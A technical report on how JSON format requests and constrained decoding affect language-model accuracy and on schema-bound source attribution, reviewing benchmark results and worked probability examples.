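Only six of the 44 models showed a statistically significant shift individually, and all six moved towards the most common answers. Parikh suspects that models have learned to give standard answers in JSON because they are trained to use tools, mostly in that format. The one-word replies in these results are very different from cited reports, but an answer drawn from several documents also involves choices with no single right outcome, such as which of ten relevant facts to mention. A format request could change those choices without affecting any accuracy score, and Parikh's results make it harder to assume that the request has no effect on recent models.

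### From puzzles to documents

Nearly all the large losses come from maths and puzzles, where the model must work through several steps to reach one final answer. Answering from documents often requires finding a statement and repeating it accurately. Lee and colleagues say that simple extraction may suffer less than the tasks they chose. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, similarly warns that its artificial tasks are stress tests and no substitute for ordinary user requests.

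Tam and colleagues' classification tasks involve reading a passage and choosing from a fixed list, which is closer to naming a source from a closed list than algebra is. In one task, the model read a paragraph about finance and put it in one of five categories. Answering in JSON changed each model's accuracy by less than three points, and four of the five models improved. In another, the model read a description of a patient and chose among 49 diseases. All five models did better in JSON, with Gemini 1.5 Flash rising from 41.6% to 60.3% and Gemma-2-9B from 22.9% to 53.0%. Tam and colleagues suggest that a structured answer keeps the model to the permitted options, while free text leaves more room for answers that stray from them or that the parser misreads.

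The effect of a fixed format depends on the kind of question, even within one test. In Fan's experiments, answering in JSON raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on law questions by 15 points and lowered it on physics questions by 13. Fan suggests that the JSON fields encouraged the model to examine the legal options one by one but interfered with derivations in physics. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but the contrast fits the other results.

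Format can still affect extraction, however. *Format Matters* (2026) covers 13 open-weight models on seven datasets, where the task was to pick out items such as names of people and places, or the details of a spoken request. The prompts asked for JSON, XML or simple pairs of names and values. The usual score for such tasks is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the model misses an item or adds a wrong one. Changing only the format moved the score by between 2 and 46 points, depending on the model and dataset, according to the French version of *Format Matters*. The study recommends trying the formats on a small part of the data before choosing one.

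The 46-point gap is larger than almost any in the maths results, but it compares one format with another, without a free-text baseline. The models also had no special training for the tasks, and some of the gap may come from output that the parser couldn't read. The result is a good reason to test several formats with a small open model, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much structure reduces accuracy.

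Stronger models' accuracy at extraction seems to vary less with the format. In *LitXBench* (2026), models extracted the details of experiments from scientific papers and wrote them as either JSON or program code. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.72 with both formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.76 with JSON and 0.77 with code, and GPT-5.2 had 0.69 with JSON and 0.73 with code. On average, the models needed about two attempts to produce valid JSON and one and a half for code. This is the closest test to answering from long documents with recent frontier models, but it too lacks a free-text baseline.

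An attribution schema could also be harder for a model than any of the schemas in these tests. Most of those required one reasoning field and one answer, while a response with twenty claims needs twenty attribution records. Haiku's trouble with the long schema suggests that length would be the first difficulty for some models, since every quotation uses up part of the output limit. A developer can check for this by looking for responses that stop at the limit.

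Benchmarks with one right answer can also miss ways that a document-based answer gets worse. If the model reports that the library reopens on 14 April but leaves out the roof inspection, a test that checks only the date will mark the answer correct. Such a test would also pass an answer that drops a relevant fact because it was hard to fit into a record, or that breaks a connected explanation into a list of separate claims. Lee and colleagues' writing tasks come closest to measuring these problems, and even models that thought first wrote worse on them in the required format.

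## Does enforcing the format during generation do further harm?

In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking for a format did more damage on average than enforcing it with a mask. Two other papers from 2026 differ on whether the mask itself does any damage. One proves that it can't if nothing else changes. The other describes a calendar test in which correct outputs fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when software enforced a schema that the model was already following.

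### Why the right answer can't become less likely

Nguyen and colleagues hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and consider only the final answer. An answer is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. At each step, masking divides the probability of every allowed token by Z, the total that the model gave to all the allowed tokens. For an answer of T tokens that the format allows, the probability after masking is therefore:

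P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is a share of the model's total probability, so it is at most 1. The product of the Zs is therefore also at most 1, and dividing the answer's probability by it can't make the answer less likely. If the mask blocks a token that the model might have written at any step, the answer becomes more likely.

Suppose the model has to name the source for the library's closing date, and the only correct output is `{"source": "notice"}`. The table's numbers are invented, and it leaves out the closing brace.

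| Token | Model's probability | Z | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| `"source":` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| `"notice"` | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.288 | 0.625 |

In the first row, the other 0.60 is the probability of words that would start an ordinary sentence. In the third row, the schema also allows `"budget"` (0.20) and `null` (0.10). The mask raises the probability of the right output from 0.18 to 0.625 (0.18 / 0.288), making it more than three times as likely.

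Many systems always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. If the model would have written the right output without the mask, each token in that output was already the most likely one. The mask allows all of them, so the output stays the same.

The result depends on which outputs count as right. In the example, the model starts an ordinary sentence 60% of the time. Suppose it then names the notice correctly 90% of the time. A program that needs JSON can't use those answers, and they count as wrong in the proof, so the mask raises accuracy from 18% to 62.5%. A lenient marker would accept them, which puts accuracy without the mask at 0.18 + 0.60 × 0.90, or 72%. The mask then lowers accuracy to 62.5%, because it forces the model into a form in which it is less reliable.

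Real tests show the same reversal. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 500 competition maths problems. When the prompt described the JSON format but nothing enforced it, 71.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct, whether or not they were in valid JSON. Enforcement reduced this to 43.6%. But only 40.4% of the prompt-only answers were both correct and in valid JSON, so by that stricter measure enforcement produced a small gain. Across the six models, enforcement lowered the score by 9 to 28 points when format was ignored, and changed it by between −0.4 and +3.4 points when valid JSON was required.

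The strict score matters to a developer whose software can read only JSON. The lenient score matters if the developer could let the model answer in prose and convert the answer afterwards.

### What ruling out impossible answers adds

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, and used an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only to convert other models' answers. The tasks were GSM8K, problems from a 2026 maths competition, Last Letter, and a harder version of Last Letter with eight names. They kept the prompt the same and added constraints in stages. A format constraint fixed the JSON fields but let the answer be any string. A validity constraint also ruled out impossible answers, such as anything other than four letters when the question gave four names.

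In 40 comparisons on the two Last Letter tasks, the format constraint never lowered a model's average accuracy. This is limited evidence that enforcement is harmless, because the models always took the most likely token and the scoring was strict, so a working mask could hardly have done any harm. The largest gains also reflect the scoring. When asked for JSON without enforcement, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K because almost none of its output would parse, and with both constraints it scored 86.7%. Nguyen and colleagues counted JSON inside a Markdown code fence as a failure, although they acknowledge that many systems accept it.

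The validity constraint did more to correct the answers. Its biggest effect was on Llama3-8B, whose Last Letter score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%, while the format constraint alone had added nothing. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". The validity constraint required four letters, which made it write "oyaa". For Qwen3.5-27B, the two constraints together raised the score from 93.9% to 95.7% with four names and from 79.5% to 83.9% with eight.

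These gains come from information in the question that the developer adds to the schema. An attribution schema can similarly list the documents in the prompt. This list prevents the model from citing invented sources, but it narrows down the right answer less than the four-letter rule does, because the model can still cite any listed document for any claim.

The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B's score on the competition problems rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, but Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The proof also doesn't show that every enforced format is a good choice. With both constraints on, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% on Last Letter when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in free text first.

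### Valid output with the wrong content

In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 artificial problems each, covering arithmetic, word manipulation, object tracking, logic and tool use. One condition asked for JSON in the prompt, and the other enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
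| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in usable output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in valid output | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The fall from 19.7% to 11.0% is on the lenient measure. On the strict measure, in the third row, enforcement lowered the average score by only one point, which could be chance. But this average combines large effects in opposite directions. The two Qwen2.5 models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, so the third model, SmolLM2-1.7B, must have gained about 16. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points. The results on the object-tracking problems are also hard to reconcile with the proof. The models' output on these problems was valid 98.7% of the time without enforcement, yet enforcement reduced accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%.

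The last row matters most to anyone supervising such a system, because a validator can't catch these errors.

The calendar test shows this more clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to return the tool name, title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every output was valid, with and without enforcement. Without enforcement, 183 were correct, 8 had only the duration wrong, 7 had only the topic wrong, and 2 had several errors. With enforcement, 96 were correct, 102 had only the duration wrong, and 2 had several errors. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model set the duration to 180 minutes.

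### Why the two results differ

Strict scoring can't explain the calendar result, because every output was already valid. The proof shows that a mask can't lower the expected number of correct outputs for the same prompt if it allows everything the validator accepts. A loss of 43.5 points is far too large to be chance, so either the prompts differed or the mask blocked some outputs that the validator would have accepted.

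The two conditions may well have used different prompts. The template Ray prints asks for JSON and names the tool, but it doesn't list field names such as `duration_minutes`. A model this small is unlikely to have guessed all of them correctly 200 times, so the prompt-only condition probably included instructions that the template leaves out. Ray doesn't say whether the enforced condition included the same instructions.

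The decoding software may also be a source of harm. A JSON validator ignores the order of the fields and the spaces between them, but a mask may permit only one order or one kind of spacing. A mask can also allow the right text while blocking the model's usual way of dividing it into tokens. *Lost in Space* (2025) describes several attempts to solve this problem. The proof is about token sequences, so it doesn't rule out harm when the mask blocks the sequence the model would have used.

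The pattern of errors supports this explanation. The duration is the only field in the calendar schema that takes a number instead of quoted text, and every failure under enforcement included a wrong duration. If the schema had overloaded a small model, mistakes should have appeared in other fields too, but failures where only the topic was wrong disappeared under enforcement. Ray could test this by running the 183 correct outputs through the mask one token at a time. If the mask blocks any of them, it is stricter than the validator.

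Ray repeated the answer-only test on a second decoding engine, SGLang, after patching it to run. The two small Qwen models gave similar results on both engines, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed. The calendar test ran on only one engine, so its result may be specific to that engine.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues found no harm from the format constraint in models with 1.7 and 2 billion parameters, while the strict loss in Ray's Qwen2.5 models grew with size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had less accuracy to lose, so this growth isn't evidence that the constraint harms larger models more.

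Lack of room for reasoning explains part of the harm. On the arithmetic problems, Ray's models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time when asked for JSON, but only a third of their output was valid, probably because they often wrote working or other text around the JSON. With the answer-only schema, they were right 5.3% of the time. In a similar example from Reddy and colleagues, a model was asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With room only for the answer, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it worked through the problem first, it correctly answered 14.

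There is also a theoretical reason for this. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues proved in 2025 that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning reduces the range of problems a model can solve. A model does limited computation per token, so writing intermediate steps lets it do more. This result is consistent with the other proof, which assumes the reasoning stays the same, because a schema that removes the reasoning breaks that assumption.

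In a smaller test of four models, Ray found that adding a field for reasoning raised accuracy under enforcement from 26.8% to 36.5%, and letting the model finish reasoning before applying the schema raised it to 40.7%. There were only 20 problems of each type, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. A lack of room for reasoning can't explain the losses in object tracking or the calendar test, where the unenforced output was already valid and so probably contained no extra reasoning.

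### Short answers from a passage

*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) used a task closer to answering from documents. It tested eleven open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on SQuAD, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a question with a phrase from it. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were further trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the right phrase, with free text before the arrow and enforced JSON after it.

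| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.5 → 59.6 | 75.1 → 72.7 |
| DeepSeek | 75.9 → 53.3 | 68.2 → 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4 → 58.1 | 67.6 → 57.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.7 → 71.5 | 81.1 → 73.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 72.0 → 38.0 | 59.4 → 50.6 |
| Phi-3 | not tested | 72.8 → 63.2 |

Schall and de Melo conclude that enforcement often helps base models and tends to hurt instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned models here fit that conclusion, as all six lost between 2 and 11 points. But only two of the five base models gained, and the other three lost at least 17 points.

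These figures don't isolate the effect of the mask, because Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt separately for each model and condition, so the prompts could differ too. The scoring also favours free text, because a response of up to 64 tokens counts as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in it. In one example about steam engines, Llama's free-text answer correctly said that engineers lengthened the valve's rubbing surfaces. Its JSON answer copied a later part of the same source sentence, which described the effect of that change. In an attribution, that quotation would be verbatim and from the right sentence but would not support the claim.

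Another test enforced JSON without asking for it in the prompt. The score of Mistral's base model fell from 71.5% to 4.6%, and that of OLMo's instruction-tuned model fell from 50.6% to 17.4%. The other five instruction-tuned models' scores changed by less than 7 points, and Phi-3's improved. A developer who enforces a schema should therefore still describe it in the prompt, especially for a base model.

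Adding a field for reasoning lowered all eleven scores, with Phi-3 falling from 63.2% to 36.8%. This may be because copying a phrase needs little reasoning, or because a long explanation left no room for the answer within the 64-token limit, if that limit still applied. Answering several questions at once was also harder. Mistral's instruction-tuned model scored 73.7% with one question per JSON object and 47.3% with several, so schemas that need many records in one response may have the same problem.

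### Changing the odds among valid outputs

Reddy and colleagues derive the same formula as Nguyen and colleagues but draw the opposite conclusion. Masking makes the right output more likely, but it also makes wrong outputs that fit the format more likely, and it may increase their probability more.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid outputs are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. Masking gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Once the first digit is 1, there is only one way to finish, but the mask doesn't account for this when the model chooses that digit. Each output had a probability of 1/8 without the mask, so masking raised all three, as the proof requires. The distortion can be much larger.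 In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), one of 17 equally likely valid strings ends up with half of the total probability.

Quotations are vulnerable to this. Suppose someone asks when the library reopens, and the model must first copy a whole sentence from the notice. It would prefer to write "The library will reopen on 14 April", which isn't an exact quotation. It starts with "The" 60% of the time, and would then go on to copy the real sentence about the closure in only 5% of those cases. It starts with "It" 30% of the time, and then copies the right sentence in 90% of cases. The remaining 10% of its outputs start with words that don't begin any sentence in the notice. (These numbers are invented.)

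| Quotation | No mask | Invalid outputs discarded | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will reopen on 14 April…" (right) | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| "The Riverside library closes…" (wrong) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Not an exact sentence | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of the right quotation has risen from 0.27 to 0.33, which is consistent with the proof, but the wrong one has become 22 times as likely. Once the model has written "The", the mask allows only the sentence about the closure. Discarding invalid outputs and retrying would give the right quotation 90% of the time, but the model would need more than three attempts on average to produce a valid one. Letting the model write its near-quotation and repairing it afterwards might be better. If it had written "The library will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection", that sentence and the right quotation would share ten of their twelve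 distinct words, which is enough for the repair method described earlier.

The mask could avoid the problem if it knew how each choice was likely to end. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability for the next token t:

P*(t) = P(t) × h(after t) / h(before t)

where h is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if left alone. In the example, h is 0.30 before the first word, 0.90 after "It" and 0.05 after "The". The correct probability of "It" is therefore 0.30 × 0.90 / 0.30, or 0.90.

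Software can't calculate h exactly, because there are too many possible continuations. ASAp, a method described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), estimates it by drawing repeated samples and reducing the probability of openings that led to dead ends. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares ASAp with two other methods, one that keeps many partial outputs going at once and one that repeatedly revises complete outputs. All three eventually reach the correct distribution, but they need extra computation or memory. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. Even the correct distribution only reproduces the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, so it can't help when the model gives a wrong output a higher probability than the right one. According to *Lost in Space*, Park and colleagues tried an adaptive method of this kind in 2024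 and did not find that it improved accuracy in every respect.

Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion by summing log(1/Z) over all steps, and call the total a "projection tax". This can overstate the harm. In the earlier example with `{"source": "notice"}`, the total is log(1/0.288), or about 1.24, mostly because the model was more likely to start with an ordinary word than a brace. But all the allowed outputs begin with the same brace and field name, so the mask doesn't change the odds between `"notice"` and `"budget"`. A low Z is harmful when the mask favours one valid output over another, or when the forced opening leads the model to skip its reasoning.

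### Drafting first

Reddy and colleagues' remedy is draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a form of two-pass generation. The first call writes a free-text draft, and the second receives the question and the draft and writes its output under a mask. With the answer already in its context, the model is more likely to choose allowed tokens without being forced. For Llama-3.2-1B, their measure of the probability the model gives to allowed tokens rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

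Across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems, average strict accuracy rose from 32.9% with ordinary masking to 43.5% with a draft. The 1-billion-parameter model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K. The extra call for the draft added about 13% to the running time for Qwen2.5-7B and 36% for the smallest model. Some of the benefit comes from writing more tokens. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same short token budget, the draft's advantage for Qwen2.5-1.5B on the competition problems fell from 23 points to 3.

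The second call can also spoil a correct draft. In the four models tested, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final output, and wrong drafts almost never did.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this in one call. The model reasons freely until it would normally stop, and the mask then makes it write the JSON. In their tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens, and Llama3-8B did about as well on Last Letter as with two calls (71.0% against 71.3%). *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025) uses more computation to extract facts from text. The model answers both with and without a mask, and a second, trained model combines the answers, because the two methods tend to make different mistakes.

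### When "no source" is the right answer

The proof applies only if the schema allows the right answer. For the unsupported claim about borrowed library books, the right value for `source` is `null`. If the schema doesn't allow `null`, the right answer has zero probability, even with a stronger model or a better draft.

The masking example at the start of the report used this claim, and the model gave `null` a probability of 0.10. Grouping the possible outputs by what a validator would notice gives:

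| Output | No mask | Mask, `null` allowed | Mask, `null` not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (`null`) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong, but names a real document | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Wrong, and a validator would reject it | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing `null` restores the guarantee and doubles the chance of the right answer. But the record is still wrong 80% of the time, and a validator can no longer detect any of the errors. The developer also has to make the model likely to choose `null`, by explaining in the prompt when to use it and including an example of an unsupported claim. A draft could also help, because if it says that neither document mentions borrowed books, `null` becomes a much more natural value for the field.

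Nguyen and colleagues asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask to block both words and allow only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, even though the models could still express the right judgment. A schema that requires a source, by contrast, gives the model no way to say that there isn't one. *Language Models Need Some Space* describes a similar problem in programming, where constraints that reject some valid programs can make a model worse at writing code that works.

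Every field that depends on the source must allow for its absence as well. If `source` can be `null` but `quote` must contain at least 20 characters from a document, the right record is still impossible. One solution is to put the source, locator and quotation inside a single `evidence` field that can be empty:

```json
{
  "claim": "Borrowers may keep their books until the Riverside library reopens.",
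  "evidence": null
}
```

This prevents half-empty records, but the model has to indicate whether evidence exists before it starts copying a passage. If it opens an evidence record and then has nothing suitable to quote, the mask prevents it from going back. Allowing `quote` to be `null` inside the record lets the model indicate at that point that it has no quotation, and software can treat a source without a quotation as no source. Schall and de Melo let their models answer `null` when a passage didn't contain the answer, but they don't report how often the models did so correctly.

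Schemas can forbid other correct answers in the same way. The claim that the library will close on 3 March for repairs costing 220,000 euros needs both documents, so a schema with room for one source per claim can't record all of its support. Before enforcing a schema, a developer can write correct records by hand for claims with one source, two sources and none, and run them through the validator and the mask. If either rejects a record, the proof gives no protection for claims of that kind.

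## Do schema-bound attributions find the right evidence, and what happens to the answer?

Even when a schema accepts every correct record, the model must still find the right passage, and having to find it may change the answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues measured both. In their framework, FullCite, a model must follow each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. They compared asking for this in the prompt, enforcing it with an automaton, and repairing quotations that were nearly right.

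The researchers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three sets of questions. ASQA supplied 580 ambiguous factual questions with an average of 1.6 documents each, BioASQ supplied 678 biomedical questions with five documents each, and ExpertQA supplied 1,519 questions from 32 fields with about three documents each. Only BioASQ already had its evidence passages marked. For the other two, GPT-5.4-mini picked out the passages and the researchers checked them, discarding about 850 questions whose documents didn't state the answer explicitly. Discarding these questions makes the test easier than ordinary use, where the documents often don't contain the answer.

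### Scoring documents and quotations

Document-F1 measures whether the model cited the right documents. It combines precision P, the share of the cited documents that are in the reference set, with recall R, the share of the reference set that the model cited:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer about the Riverside library needs both the notice and the budget but cites only the notice, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

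Snippet-F1 does the same for the quoted text. In a simplified version with one quotation, suppose the reference passage is "closes for roof repairs on 3 March" and the model quotes the whole sentence, "The Riverside library closes for roof repairs on 3 March". The quotation contains all seven reference words, so R is 1, but three of its ten words are extra, so P is 0.7 and F1 is 0.82. If the model quotes the sentence about reopening instead, it shares only "roof" and "on" with the reference and scores 0.22. The score slightly penalises a fuller quotation and would heavily penalise a different passage that supported the claim just as well.

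### Which method found the evidence

The table gives document-F1 and then snippet-F1, both out of 100. The last three rows cover two outside methods described earlier, ReClaim and generate-then-retrieve. ReClaim doesn't name documents, so it has only a snippet score.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen, enforced | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
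| Qwen, repaired | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma, prompted | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma, enforced | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Gemma, repaired | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |
| ReClaim, Qwen | – / 58.2 | – / 44.0 | – / 33.6 |
| ReClaim, Gemma | – / 42.2 | – / 10.3 | – / 13.1 |
| Generate-then-retrieve | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

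Enforcement and repair helped most on ASQA, where Qwen's snippet-F1 rose from 12.8 to 55.1 with enforcement and 61.9 with repair. Generate-then-retrieve scored 75.1, even though the answering model cited nothing. But ASQA has fewer than two documents per question, so a search has little chance of picking the wrong one. On BioASQ, which has five per question, generate-then-retrieve scored only 16.8.

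BioASQ also provides the weakest support for structure. Gemma's snippet-F1 fell from 28.8 with a prompt to about 21 with either alternative. Qwen's snippet-F1 improved, but its document-F1 fell. ReClaim with Qwen achieved the best result, but ReClaim with Gemma did worse than prompting Gemma. No method was best everywhere, and the choice between the two models often mattered as much as the choice of method.

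Prompting scored low mostly because citations were missing or pointed to the wrong passage, not because the models copied badly. When the prompted models quoted the right passage, the overlap with the reference wording was 71% to 81%. On BioASQ, they named the right document without quoting from it about 13% of the time. Enforcement and repair both made the model start again, up to three times, if its citations were invalid. Some of their advantage must come from those extra attempts rather than from the automaton or the text matching. A fairer test would have given the prompted models the same number of attempts.

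The ratings of support look much better than the snippet scores. GPT-5.4 rated each quotation from 1 to 5 on how well it supported its claim, and the average was high for every method and highest for repair. Two of the researchers rated 50 of Gemma's repaired citations in the same way. Their disagreements with each other and with GPT-5.4 were most often over neighbouring scores, such as 1 and 2.

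Both sets of results can be right. Raters judge only existing citations, so uncited claims don't lower the average. A passage outside the reference set can also support a claim. Because the model writes the claim and the quotation together, it can word the claim to fit the quotation, even if the claim answers the question poorly.

The models also cited documents near the start of the prompt more often than later ones. On BioASQ, 81.8% of the prompted models' citations went to the first two of the five documents, where an even spread would give 40%. The share was similar with enforcement (83.9%) and repair (82.3%), since neither favours one document over another. Yeginbergen and colleagues connect the pattern to models' known tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. But if BioASQ tends to list the most useful documents first, some of the skew is justified. Shuffling the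 documents would show how much of it comes from their position.

### Current models copy well but cite too little

Larger and newer models can usually copy quotations accurately without help. The clinical study by Zhang and colleagues used only prompting, and eleven of its fourteen models attached a verbatim quotation to more than 90% of their claims. For those eleven, the quotations fully supported between 33% (Kimi K3) and 78% (GPT-5 mini) of all their claims.

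Most of the missing evidence was in text the model had already read. When a judging model searched those sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims from claude-opus-5 rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure may be too high, because the same judge both found the new evidence and approved it. Telling the models that their quotations must support every point of a claim also helped most of them, to varying degrees. A repair step for a strong model should therefore look for missing passages rather than miscopied words.

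Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found a similar gap when they hid two relevant lines in a long book and asked models to cite both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each line at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main line 65% of the time and the second 21%.

The second line stated something the model probably already knew. If one line says that Stuart is vegan and another says that brandade contains fish, a model asked who can't eat brandade may take it for granted that the dish contains fish, but a reader who has never heard of brandade needs both lines.

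Citation accuracy also depends on the size of the unit that a model has to cite. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into numbered blocks of 1 to 32 sentences and asked four open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, to cite the blocks. They chose the best block size for each dataset using half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. Citing blocks of the chosen size instead of single sentences raised citation F1 by 16% to 30%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score rose from 0.520 to 0.675.

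Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which counts a whole block as relevant if any part of it is relevant. Wang and colleagues argue that the scoring can't explain the whole pattern, because recall doesn't depend on how the text is divided and it usually fell at the largest block sizes. They didn't measure how long readers took to check the larger blocks.

Block size had little effect on answer correctness. Moving from single sentences to the block size that gave the best citations changed correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%, depending on the model. This suggests that developers can choose the block size that suits readers without much effect on the answer. The experiment doesn't show whether citing itself lowers correctness, because every condition required citations.

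### FullCite's answers with and without citations

Yeginbergen and colleagues included a condition without citations. The table covers most of their question types. For yes/no questions, it gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". For the other types it covers, it gives ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps.

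| Questions | No citations | Prompted | Repaired | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| BioASQ, factual | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
| BioASQ, lists | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summaries | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| ExpertQA, lists | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summaries | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
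| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |

At face value, the benefits are large. On BioASQ's factual questions, the score rose from 36.7 without citations to about 52 with repair or enforcement. Averaged over the four BioASQ question types, repair raised the score by 19.9 points and asking for citations alone raised it by 17.9, so most of the apparent benefit doesn't depend on repair or enforcement.

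The comparison with uncited answers is hard to trust, however, because Yeginbergen and colleagues don't say which model produced these scores or whether it saw the documents when it answered without citations. If it didn't, the table mostly shows that documents help. The yes/no score of 38.6 is also suspiciously low. A model that answered "yes" to every question would get the same score if "yes" were the right answer to 63% of them.

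The three citation conditions are easier to compare because the model had the documents in all of them. On ASQA, the score fell from 26.7 with prompting to 15.3 with repair and 12.5 with enforcement. Yeginbergen and colleagues point to refusals, since the system returns "Cannot answer using provided documents" if every retry fails. This happened on 41.7% of the ASQA questions with repair and 56.6% with enforcement, compared with 0.2% with prompting.

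A rough calculation supports them. The refusal rates aren't divided by model, but they fit Gemma. If a refusal scores zero, document-F1 can't exceed 58.3 with repair or 43.4 with enforcement. Gemma scored just below both limits, and Qwen scored far above them. Suppose the answer scores also come from Gemma, and that a refusal scores about zero there too. The average score for the questions it did answer is then:

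repaired: 15.3 / 0.583 = 26.2

enforced: 12.5 / 0.434 = 28.8

Prompting scored 26.7, so the refusals could explain the whole drop in score. The questions that weren't refused may have been easier, but there is no sign here that attributions made the remaining answers worse.

The refusals are still a serious problem. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some may have been correct because the documents lacked explicit evidence, though they had already removed the questions where they noticed this. The retries may have added to the failures. Under enforcement, each retry raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, by 0.5 from a starting value of 0.7. A third retry would run at 2.2, a temperature at which text is often incoherent.

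Their explanation of the yes/no results is less convincing. Prompting did best on these questions, which they call an artefact because the prompted models often answered without citing anything. On BioASQ, the citation rate for yes/no questions was 36% with prompting and about 90% with the other methods. But macro-F1 depends only on whether the "yes" or "no" is right, so leaving out a citation can't raise it directly. More likely, making the models cite lowered their accuracy, by 12 points with repair and 18 with enforcement. Refusals made up 5% or less of BioASQ responses overall, too few to explain much of this drop unless nearly all of them fell on yes/no questions. A developer may still reasonably prefer a less accurate system that shows its evidence.

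ROUGE-L is a poor measure of correctness, so the other rows are weaker evidence of either a gain or a loss in answer quality. If the reference answer is "It will reopen on 14 April if the roof passes inspection", the short answer "14 April" scores 0.31, while the full sentence with the wrong month scores 0.91. A model that has just copied a passage may reuse more of the passage's wording in the next claim, which would raise its BioASQ score even if the answer were no more accurate.

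### Other comparisons on the same questions

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, compared answers with and without citations on 1,000 questions about long documents, giving the models the documents in both cases. For the cited answers, the prompt numbered the sentences, included one worked example and asked the model to cite sentences as it wrote. GPT-4o then rated the answers with the citations removed.

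| Model | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 |
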